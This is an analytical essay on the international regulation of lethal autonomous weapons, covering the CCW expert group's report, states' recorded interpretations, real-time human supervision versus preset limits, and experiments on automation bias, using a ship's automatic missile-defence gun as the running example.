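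The restriction to military objects had been removed even earlier, from the July draft. The ICRC noted this in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and asked for targets to be restricted to military objectives by nature, such as missiles and warships, and for a ban on targeting people.

States also disagreed about whether they could choose among the measures. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum that always applies, while Israel, Canada and Australia saw them as options that depend on the circumstances. Norway thought the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording helped states to agree, but it also lets two states accept the same list while disagreeing about whether they have to follow it.

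### The other cuts

Human Rights Watch called the final report "significantly watered down" and said Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on the changes. It said the report no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, or their predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

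The December draft had expressly required designers and developers to take its prohibitions and measures into account, so the cut to the text on design and development weakens the case for relying on decisions made before a weapon is used. The chair said, however, that the report still contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's lifecycle, based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

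Human Rights Watch also said that negotiators had narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law alone. This may slightly overstate the change. The chair described control and human judgement as a way to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had suggested. Norway took that phrase to include human rights law where it applies in war, and Australia took it to include the rules on state responsibility.

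### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The group's December characterisation followed the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but described the system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. A system still fit the characterisation if a person set the parameters of the target, or if someone could use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy an object.

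Aurel Sari analyses the final wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Paragraph 25 now describes weapons and components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" carrying out a whole engagement by itself, from identifying the target onwards, "in a way that results in loss of life".

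Hours before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood this paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, "is capable of" applies to everything that follows it, including the manner of engagement. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function but had not adopted them.

The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which appears in a sub-paragraph on what people decide in advance. It means a group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction between a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a type of aircraft.

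### An automatic missile defence under paragraph 25

In automatic mode, a Phalanx's radars, computer and gun operate together without human intervention. If the crew has raised the minimum speed for a target, that only narrows the class of objects from which the system selects targets. According to the chair's explanation, the gun still falls within paragraph 25.

It is harder to tell whether the gun engages targets "in a way that results in loss of life". It is meant to destroy missiles, which have nobody aboard, but because it fires at fast incoming objects, it could also hit a crewed aircraft. If purpose and primary function are irrelevant, that possibility is enough, so the gun seems to fall within the characterisation, as would most automatic missile defences. Only a defence whose engagements could not kill anyone would clearly fall outside it.

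Read literally, paragraph 25 also covers the same gun in manual mode, because changing the mode does not change its capabilities. British ministers raised this problem in 2024, when they objected to defining autonomous weapons by capability and ignoring the controls around them. Britain nonetheless joined the consensus and welcomed the report. It gave up little, since the elements are not binding and paragraph 25 leaves room for future understandings. The December version of that proviso expressly allowed for the possible exclusion of certain types of system, so states could still seek an exemption for missile defences.

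A weapon can fall within paragraph 25 and still be lawful. France described the report as prohibiting some systems and regulating others. A missile defence that its crew can use in compliance with humanitarian law would be among the regulated systems. A captain who judges what the gun is likely to hit, sets its limits accordingly and switches it on exercises indirect control, even if nobody could stop the first shot. If the ship then enters a busy air route, Norway's argument about constant care suggests that the captain must make that judgement again.

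The new wording may cover components outside the ship. Sari points out that "functionally integrated" covered only components with a meaningful link to the weapon. It would have excluded a weather station that gives a missile battery useful but unnecessary data. Components that merely operate together can form a looser network that may change from one engagement to the next. A radar on another vessel might then count as part of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. The chair maintained that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided a term that delegations interpreted in different ways. Sari expressed doubts about this in EJIL: Talk! in October.

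### The readings that states put on record

Türkiye set out the conditions on which it would join the consensus. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also understood the paragraph on mission parameters to allow functions such as navigation and self-protection within limits that a human had already authorised. It read "must" in the elements as reflecting obligations that each state already has. This last condition matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of the duty of constant care that Norway cited.

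Türkiye's view that direct control need not be constant was common ground. The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, had told the group that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but does require people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Norway and Pakistan also accepted Türkiye's point, though they wanted stronger wording.

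Russia went further at the preparatory meeting, where it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It called human control an important means of ensuring compliance with humanitarian law, but said that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. Under that reading, a government could accept the requirement of control and decide for itself what satisfies it, with no common minimum. Bangladesh had warned during the final week that indirect control must not become "merely remote or procedural", and Nigeria wanted the group to rule out nominal control. A state's recorded interpretation does not change what the group adopted, but it indicates what that state will argue when negotiators return to the wording.

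### The vote in New York and the November conference

By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its parties. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on negotiating an instrument. The ICRC described the resolution as a call by 163 states, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

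The convention's parties met in Geneva in November for their Seventh Review Conference, where a majority was not enough to settle the matter. At least 50 countries, including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted a strict timetable for agreeing binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel had signalled that they would oppose such rules, and the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

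The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

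Until the experts finish their work, existing humanitarian law and national policy govern how a captain may use an automatic defence. The experts also left some issues unresolved in September. France wants them to return to limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and France and the United States want more work on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

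## The case for real-time human supervision

Sri Lanka opposed "indirect" control at the United Nations because it would let machines attack without real-time supervision. The objection rests on the claim that people who set a weapon's limits in advance will fail to foresee some of the situations it will meet. Someone who is watching when the weapon finds a target can notice that the situation has changed, consider facts that the limits don't cover, and refuse to attack.

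The roboticist Noel Sharkey put this case to governments in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a short paper for the Geneva talks. He writes that a commander or operator should "be able to perceive and react to any change or unanticipated situations" that arise after the planning. In one of his examples, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter, but a quick look around might reveal that he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Nobody drawing up a target profile would think to include an exception for this situation.

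Sharkey uses the example to warn about hasty human judgement, because a rushed operator would also see only a man with a rifle. The case for supervision therefore depends on whether the supervisor has the chance to look around.

The ability to refuse an attack also matters legally, because Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A supervisor who has doubts can hold fire, but a weapon that has matched a person to its target profile will attack unless someone has programmed it to account for that kind of doubt.

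The public seems to share the worry. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. A survey like this can show that people want a human in charge, but it can't show whether that human would catch a mistake.

### Sharkey's five levels

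Sharkey's levels of control come from research on supervisory control, the study of how people oversee automated machinery.

| Level | Who does what | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Could be acceptable if the person really deliberates |
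| 3 | A program picks a target and a person must approve it | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | The attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program picks a target and attacks with no human involvement | The attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's criticism of level 3 is surprising, because at that level nothing happens without a person's consent. Sharkey argues that people have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one, which stress or hurry disrupts. When people reason fast, they settle on one answer without looking for others, make up a story to fit the fragments they have, favour whatever someone has suggested, and ignore missing evidence. Showing people a single target to approve encourages that kind of reasoning. Choosing from a list takes more thought, although Sharkey warns that people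 may simply accept the top item if the program ranks the targets.

Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. In related work on planning for the same missile, Cummings found that adding automation did not necessarily improve performance.

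Level 4 has the same weakness, and the person also has to act to prevent an attack. Sharkey argues that a short time limit leaves "no room for doubt or deliberation" and undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. The paper's example is the US Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war.

A Phalanx gun, a ship's last defence against missiles, operates at level 3 in manual mode and at level 4 in automatic mode with an operator ready to override it. Sharkey rejects both levels and makes no exception for anti-missile weapons. Read literally, the guidelines would rule out the usual ways of operating the gun.

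### Who asks for approval of every attack

Sharkey argues that a person must know the target area at the time of each specific attack and take an active part in deciding on the attack, rather than just approve it. Article 36's original demand was similar but looser, since one attack could include several targets.

Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions allowed for an operator who can only override the weapon. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the November review conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, but did not ask for a person to approve each attack.

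Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch helped to found, takes a similar position. Its *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, urged states to "reject the automation of killing" and to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, which Human Rights Watch also supports. Such a ban would in effect require a person to select every human target. For other weapons, the coalition puts more weight on understanding than on consent. Its *Box IV* (2026), also addressed to the GGE, described an adequate understanding of a system's effects where it will be used as a key part of meaningful control. It also called automation bias a threat to that control and said that many of the more complex systems could not be under meaningful control at all.

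A crew could meet much of this demand before switching the weapon on. The campaigners and the British government therefore disagree less about missile defence than their slogans suggest. They disagree more about weapons that target people and about machine-learning systems whose effects nobody can predict.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose combining the positions by turning a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels into if-then rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states which level of control the law should require for that use. These rules are similar in form to the British idea of context-appropriate involvement, but an officer could use them to determine which level applies.

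### Approval and veto when time is short

A weapon that needs approval fires only if a person consents, while a weapon subject to a veto fires unless a person stops it. With unlimited time and an attentive supervisor, the two arrangements have much the same effect, because the supervisor reaches a decision either way. They differ when the supervisor has not decided by the deadline, because only the weapon subject to a veto then fires.

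Suppose that when a supervisor finishes judging a track, the judgement is right nine times in ten, both for real missiles and for harmless aircraft that fit the target profile. Suppose also that the supervisor finishes 90% of judgements in time when the deadline is long, but only 20% when it is short.

| Arrangement | Share of real missiles fired at | Share of harmless aircraft fired at |
|---|---|---|
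| Approval, long deadline | 81% | 9% |
| Veto, long deadline | 91% | 19% |
| Approval, short deadline | 18% | 2% |
| Veto, short deadline | 98% | 82% |

With the short deadline, requiring approval keeps aircraft safe mainly because the weapon hardly ever fires, so it provides almost no defence. The veto keeps the defence working but prevents fewer than one in five wrong shots. In both cases the operator is on the loop, and an official could truthfully report that a human was supervising.

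The better arrangement depends on how much harm waiting could do. If a drone's software has picked out a suspected fighter in a town, holding fire will often cause only a delay, so it makes sense to require a person's approval before each strike. If a ship's crew holds fire against a missile, the ship may be hit, so navies accept a system that fires unless a person vetoes it. The example also assumes that people judge as accurately in a hurry as they do with time to think, which makes both arrangements look better than they are.

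### What a supervisor needs

Sharkey's conditions cover awareness of the situation, active thought, time and a way to stop the attack. Adding authority gives a fuller list, which a navy could check against the post of a Phalanx operator:

- **Information.** The operator needs evidence from outside the weapon, such as data from the ship's other radars and the identification signals that the gun does not read. An operator who sees only the gun's own track can do little more than repeat its judgement.
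- **Understanding.** The operator must know what the gun responds to and how it goes wrong.
- **Time.** The operator has to notice the track, think about it and act before the gun fires.
- **Authority.** The operator must be free to stop the gun without asking permission or expecting punishment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who obeyed would then approve bad targets without showing any personal bias.
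- **A working means of stopping.** The override has to act quickly enough, and it has to work when the gun is malfunctioning.

Jungherr and colleagues give a similar account of what makes a person in the loop more than a formality, but add that the person must be answerable for the outcome.

A navy can supply most of these things through equipment, training and orders. Time is different, because the enemy's missile largely determines it.

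### How often people accept a machine's mistake

Two recent experiments with simulated military targets produced very different results. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

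The study measured automation bias using the easier trials, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. These switches made up 3.9% of all easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, for cadets and 9.0% for civilians.

People in both groups of the experiment also failed to switch to the advice in about 45% of the trials where it was correct. Kahn and colleagues treat this as aversion to algorithms, but the number of trials suggests that the count includes people whose first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is weak evidence of distrust.

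Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants, who had no time limit, had to say which it had been and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which participants did not know was random.

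When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% when the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. They had seen a reminder that errors could kill children, and said afterwards that they had taken the task seriously.

The most likely reason for the gap is that West Point's cadets could check the advice, whereas Holbrook's participants could not because they had only their memory of a picture they had seen for less than a second. Extra time therefore gave Holbrook's participants no new information. This explanation is tentative because the tasks and participants also differed in other ways. If it is right, extra seconds would help a ship's operator only if the operator also had a second source of information to consult.

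Wrong advice attributed to an AI can mislead even experts who have the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

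### What time pressure does

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 civilians to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

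People changed their answers more often when they had less viewing time, in 17.7% of trials at two seconds and 14.8% at ten. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict cut their accuracy by about 44% at two seconds and 31% at ten, relative to their first answers. People accepted many of the system's errors at every speed, but the experiment does not show whether haste makes them accept more, because the difference between speeds was not statistically significant and the system made only two errors at each speed.

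People using the system did worse than the system alone, which is a more awkward result for the case for supervision. They were right 65.3% of the time unaided and 78.9% with its help, while the system alone was right 92.3% of the time. People must therefore have overruled a correct verdict in at least 13 of every 100 trials.

A supervisor with a veto could make the same kind of mistake by blocking a shot at a real missile. A simple inequality shows when the veto does more good than harm. Let *e* be the share of engagements in which the machine has the wrong target, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches, and *b* the share of correct engagements that the supervisor blocks by mistake. Let *H* be the harm from one wrong shot and *L* the harm from letting one missile through. The supervisor helps if

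*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *b* × *L*

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 engagements, and the supervisor catches half of its errors but blocks 2% of its correct shots. The left side is then 0.005*H* and the right side 0.0198*L*, so the veto is worth having only if a wrong shot does more than about four times as much harm as a missile that gets through. That may be true if the wrong target is a full airliner, but it will not be if the gun's usual mistake is to fire at birds. As the machine becomes more reliable, the supervisor must block a smaller share of correct shots for the veto to remain worthwhile.

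### Approval and veto in the same simulation

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared the two arrangements. After at least 90 minutes of training, twelve people each supervised four simulated armed drones in two 30-minute sessions. In three versions of the software, the operator gave the commands to arm and fire. In the fourth, the drones armed and fired by themselves when their rules allowed, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each step.

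The operators with a veto performed best on several measures, and their drones spent the least time waiting for attention. But these operators also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Instructions could change during the mission, and the operator had to notice when a planned strike was no longer appropriate. Supporters of supervision want a person present for this task, but a 30-second veto did not make people reliable at it. Only three people used each version, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

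It also measured how long drones waited because the operator had lost situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Most of the time drones spent waiting for a human was due to the operator not noticing that they needed attention. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this sets a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise.

Operators also have trouble staying vigilant on long watches. *Automation*, an older study, compared people doing identical tasks with and without an automated aid. It attributed the aided group's missed events to the presence of the aid, not to general complacency, though that group did modestly better on everything else. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of failure, because the AI always gave its input before participants had a chance to correct their answers. The recent targeting experiments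 do not test the conditions a Phalanx operator faces, who may watch a quiet screen for hours before the one track that matters appears.

### Whether people would refuse

A supervisor might see the situation correctly and still defer on the moral question. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months in a command simulation with an adviser. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then responded on a five-point scale to a written dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

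The adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets (48%) changed their answer, and 28 of them changed it again when then advised to protect civilians instead. These are not error rates, because the dilemma had no correct answer. Every cadet received advice, so some might have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice.

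The robot and the human had almost the same effect, so the results give no reason to think that machines are unusually persuasive. They do weaken the idea that a supervisor makes an independent moral judgement about each attack, because whoever frames the recommendation has some influence over whether the supervisor refuses.

### Training, design and fewer systems

Supporters of supervision can answer that most of these failures are avoidable. West Point cadets accepted fewer than half as many of the AI's errors as civilians did. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they learned it had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians,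 but the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

Other work supports training but does not suggest that it is enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study in which people classified tissue samples, found that a warning reduced the bias they picked up from a faulty AI. Even the most experienced of the radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, which suggests that training has limits. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users but adds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots.

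Better interfaces might help more. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment, people chose between a recommended plan and an alternative. Greater transparency helped them decide when to follow the recommendation, but telling them how confident the automation was did not. For a ship's gun, this suggests that showing operators which tests a track has passed would help more than showing only a confidence percentage.

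However, one version of the MIT software, which warned operators about busy periods ahead and suggested ways to spread out the work, produced the worst performance because people tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones and became overwhelmed.

Giving each operator fewer systems to supervise addresses the loss of awareness that Mitchell and colleagues measured, but it requires more crew, which reduces one of the attractions of automation. It also adds little time to react, because even an operator assigned to a single gun would have only the seconds that the missile's speed allows.

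### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not try to model how armed forces identify targets. Their participants worked alone, with a robot whose advice was no better than chance. A warship's operator works in a crew, has practised with the same equipment for months, and can ask a colleague what another sensor shows. Background also matters. *Leading the Convoy* compared military and civilian participants in the same simulation and found that the two groups experienced it differently and made different decisions.

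Combat could also make supervision worse. Laboratory volunteers are not exhausted, afraid or under fire. Machine errors are far more common in experiments than they would be in a weapon fit for service, because researchers need enough errors to measure. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A gun that has worked correctly for years may therefore get less scrutiny than the AI in any of these tests.

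It is also unknown how often a trained crew would stop a wrong shot in eight seconds, which may be all the time a ship's Phalanx operator has between lock-on and the first shot. The experiments did not test this. Participants at West Point had a similar time to identify an aircraft, but they were not trying to stop a weapon that was about to fire. Participants in the MIT simulation were trying to stop one, but they had up to 30 seconds.

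## The case for control through settings chosen in advance

The case for preset limits begins with the time they allow for judgment. An operator with eight seconds to judge a track has to do it alone, while an officer who sets the same weapon's limits the day before can ask a lawyer, study the air-traffic schedules and revise the limits if a colleague objects. If a commander understands a weapon and fixes what it may hit, where, for how long and how often, the commander has decided the outcome as surely as someone who presses a button for each shot, and the weapon only has to find the targets.

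*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) supports part of this argument. In NATO practice, selecting a target means narrowing a large pool of candidates in stages. Political leaders decide which kinds of target to consider, intelligence staff assess the candidates, lawyers check them, and the attacking unit confirms it has found the right one. An autonomous weapon that matches tracks to a target profile does only some of the last steps. Sari concludes that even a genuinely autonomous weapon does not select targets entirely by itself, because people choose the category of target it looks for.

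Campaigners accept that settings matter. Article 36 (2024) wants the law to require that users understand what would trigger the weapon, evaluate the place where they will use it, and limit how long it runs and over what area. Armed forces have long relied on such limits, and Watts told Parliament that British forces have run air defences within set control parameters for decades. According to UNIDIR's *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), participants in the debate now widely recognise three practical forms of control: over the weapon's parameters, over its environment, and through human interaction during use. They disagree about whether control over parameters and environment can ever make up for a lack of human interaction during use.

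*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, proposes a test under which users must be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent over the force in each specific attack. The study adds that decisions made at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use. A limit that an engineer set in the factory therefore counts as a ship's captain's decision only after the captain has considered whether it suits the ship's current waters and traffic.

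### What each setting can exclude

Most settings fall into the types that Boulanin and colleagues describe, to which a limit on the number of engagements is a natural addition. On a ship's automatic gun they would work like this:

| Setting | Who usually fixes it | What it can exclude | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type and profile | Engineers write the tests, and planners or crew narrow them | Objects that measurably differ from the target, such as slow aircraft | Harmless objects that produce the same readings |
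| Area | Planners and the captain | Anything outside the boundary | Harmless traffic that crosses it |
| Duration | The captain, or a timer | Any engagement after time runs out | Changes that happen before then |
| Number of engagements | Planners, the captain, or the size of the magazine | A long run of wrong shots | The first wrong shot |
| Weapon effects | Designers, and whoever chooses the ammunition | Damage beyond a known distance | Harm to anything within it |
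| No-strike lists and protected flight paths | Planners and crew | Places and routes on the list | Anything missing from the list |
| Fail-safes | Engineers, with thresholds that the crew can adjust | Firing after a fault that the system detects | Faults that it does not detect |

Of the settings chosen in advance, the target profile contributes most to human control. Moyes (2019), in *‘Target profiles’ as a basis for rules relating to autonomy*, points out that operators also depend on it to understand what the system can do.

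Narrowing the profile can exclude real threats. Airliners cruise at around Mach 0.8 and some anti-ship missiles fly no faster, so no minimum speed can exclude every airliner and still include every missile. A strong tailwind makes the overlap worse, because the ship's radar measures how fast the aircraft is approaching, not its speed through the air. If the crew sets the minimum high enough to protect airliners, slow missiles and drones get through. Boulanin and colleagues identify a deeper limitation: an object can gain or lose legal protection when its use changes, even though its heat, shape and speed stay the same.

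Area and duration are closely linked, because a weapon that covers a larger area for longer will meet more situations that nobody foresaw. On a ship, how the crew defines the area also matters, because a zone set as ten miles around the ship moves with it. A setting the captain approved for open ocean may cover a ferry route by evening.

The crew can also control the surroundings, for example by declaring an area closed to civilian ships and aircraft and enforcing the closure. This makes every other setting safer because fewer harmless objects could match the target profile. It works only on people who hear the warning and obey it, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that closing an area does not relieve the crew of its legal duties.

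### A worked example: one hour and thirty days

The figures in this example are invented. A ship runs an automatic gun over a defended zone at sea. Two harmless aircraft enter the zone each hour, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching the target profile, and the gun fires at whatever matches. If *r* is the number of harmless aircraft per hour, *t* the number of hours and *p* the chance of a match, the expected number of wrong engagements is

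*E* = *r* × *t* × *p*

The expected number of wrong engagements is 2 × 1 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 per active hour, or one per 5,000 active hours. Over 30 days of continuous activity, or 720 hours, the expected number is 0.144. If the matches are independent of each other, the chance of at least one wrong engagement in that month is about 13%.

The gun and its profile are the same in both cases, but the captain who runs it for an hour takes 1/720 of the risk. A time limit is a form of control because it lets the captain reduce the risk without knowing anything about the next aircraft to arrive.

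The choice of area affects the risk by changing *r*. If aircraft cross the region evenly and in straight lines, the number entering a circular zone is proportional to its radius, so halving the radius halves the risk. Changing the location can reduce the risk far more. Under an air route with 20 aircraft an hour, thirty days of operation would give 1.44 expected wrong engagements, so the captain should expect to shoot down somebody harmless. A cap on engagements does not prevent the first wrong engagement, but a cap of two would stop the gun after two if a fault made every aircraft match the profile.

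All of this depends on knowing *p*, which is hard to establish when it is small. To be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than 1 in 10,000, testers would need to see about 30,000 harmless aircraft pass without a match. At two aircraft an hour, that would take more than 20 months. After only 1,000 clean passes, *p* could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, and the thirty-day figure could be 4.3 instead of 0.144.

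The chance of a match can also change with conditions. Suppose a radar fault raises *p* to 1 in 100 on one of the thirty days. That day adds 0.48 expected wrong engagements, more than three times as many as the other 29 days combined. Tests in normal conditions would not reveal this increase. Errors may also repeat, because a scheduled flight that fits the profile on Monday will probably fit it on Tuesday.

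In war, an enemy also controls some of what the sensors detect. An enemy who learns the settings can send decoys that match them until the gun reaches its cap, or build a missile that flies just below the minimum speed. A captain who relies on settings has therefore decided the outcome only to the extent that the error rate is known for the conditions the ship will meet. That rate could plausibly be known for an hour in an empty stretch of ocean, but much less plausibly for a month in a busy strait.

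### The Red Cross version

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes the strictest version of the case. It argues that someone who activates an autonomous weapon cannot know which object will trigger it, or exactly when and where. The user must therefore judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and period of use, allowing for changes that a reasonable person would foresee. Nobody can do that if the range of possible strikes is open-ended, so the limits must narrow it until a person can.

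The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. For all others, the treaty would:

- allow only targets that are military objectives by nature;
- limit the duration, the area and the scale of use, including the number of engagements;
- confine use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
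- require effective supervision and a timely means of intervening, as far as feasible.

The ICRC differs from the British government on the last item. It asks for both settings chosen in advance and supervision, rather than either one alone.

It objects to targeting people because their legal status can change within seconds, for reasons that sensors capture poorly. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one may produce similar readings. States disagree about whether a white flag means surrender or a request to talk. A civilian who steals weapons from a base loses protection from attack during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if the aim is to sell them, and no target profile could detect that difference.

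In August 2026 the ICRC proposed treaty wording that would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact" of people, or by any other profile that represents people. The wording classifies weapons by what their sensors look for, not by who dies. A warship or a tank counts as an object even with a crew inside, so an autonomous weapon could still lawfully kill soldiers, provided it was targeting their vehicle.

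The rule about objects follows the same logic. A hotel is a lawful target only while it houses troops, and a bridge may become one because enemy forces are about to cross it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A setting that allowed attacks on that bus could become wrong within hours. A warship, by contrast, stays a military objective. It is also easier to tell a warship from a merchant ship by its signature than to tell an army utility truck from the same model full of fleeing civilians.

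The history of mines offers some support for writing settings into law. The ICRC treats mines set off by their victims as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the user fixes everything in advance and nobody supervises them. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. Rules from 1996 required fences, monitoring and limits on how long some landmines stay active. Most states found those rules too weak for mines triggered by people and banned such mines in 1997, while anti-vehicle mines remained lawful. This precedent suggests that limits on time and place cannot make up for a bad target profile.

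### Why missile defence passes more easily

An incoming missile meets the ICRC's test better than almost any other target. It is a military objective by nature from launch to impact, has nobody aboard, cannot surrender, and has no civilian use. The defending gun has a short range and needs to be active only while an attack is likely. At sea, the crew can often keep civilian traffic away or avoid it. The ICRC says most autonomous weapons are currently used against missiles, radars or warships in places without civilians, and almost all are supervised.

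But the rule about military objectives by nature applies to what the crew means to hit, and a target profile based on speed and heading may also match other objects. A gun beneath a busy air route fails the ICRC's condition that no civilian objects be present, even though its intended target is lawful.

The ICRC does not automatically exclude attacks that are too fast to supervise. It asks for supervision and intervention only as far as feasible, and otherwise requires a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself. But it adds that a weapon's speed does not excuse its users from taking precautions. If they could feasibly use another weapon that leaves time to intervene and so reduces the danger to civilians, the law may require them to do so. A captain relying on this exception would have to show that the threat required such speed, not merely that the ship's system was fast.

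Read literally, the ICRC's rule would limit how ships can defend themselves. A fishing boat packed with explosives is a military objective because of its use, not its nature, and the same is arguably true of a shop-bought drone carrying a grenade. The rule would stop a ship from engaging either one autonomously, although they can be as dangerous as a missile and may arrive in numbers that a crew cannot handle one by one. A drafter could add an exception for objects that are visibly attacking, but the weapon would then have to recognise an attack, which is the kind of judgement about use that the rule is meant to avoid.

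### When settings go out of date

The most common objection is that a setting reflects only what people knew when they chose it. Amoroso and Tamburrini raise this against the Dutch position that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They find that position largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which appear after planning ends, and deeply problematic where civilians are present.

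Sari reaches a related conclusion from the duty to verify targets. That duty concerns the actual object the weapon is about to strike, and nobody knows at activation which object that will be. A planner can establish in advance that the enemy's missiles are lawful targets, but not that a particular track tomorrow will be a missile. Verification therefore cannot be complete when the crew switches the weapon on. The ICRC holds that people must finish their legal assessments by then, because no person acts afterwards. The disagreement depends partly on when an "attack" begins in law. For a missile gun, Sari's reading gives more weight to the quality of the gun's own final checks, while the ICRC's gives more weight to how far the crew has narrowed the possibilities beforehand.

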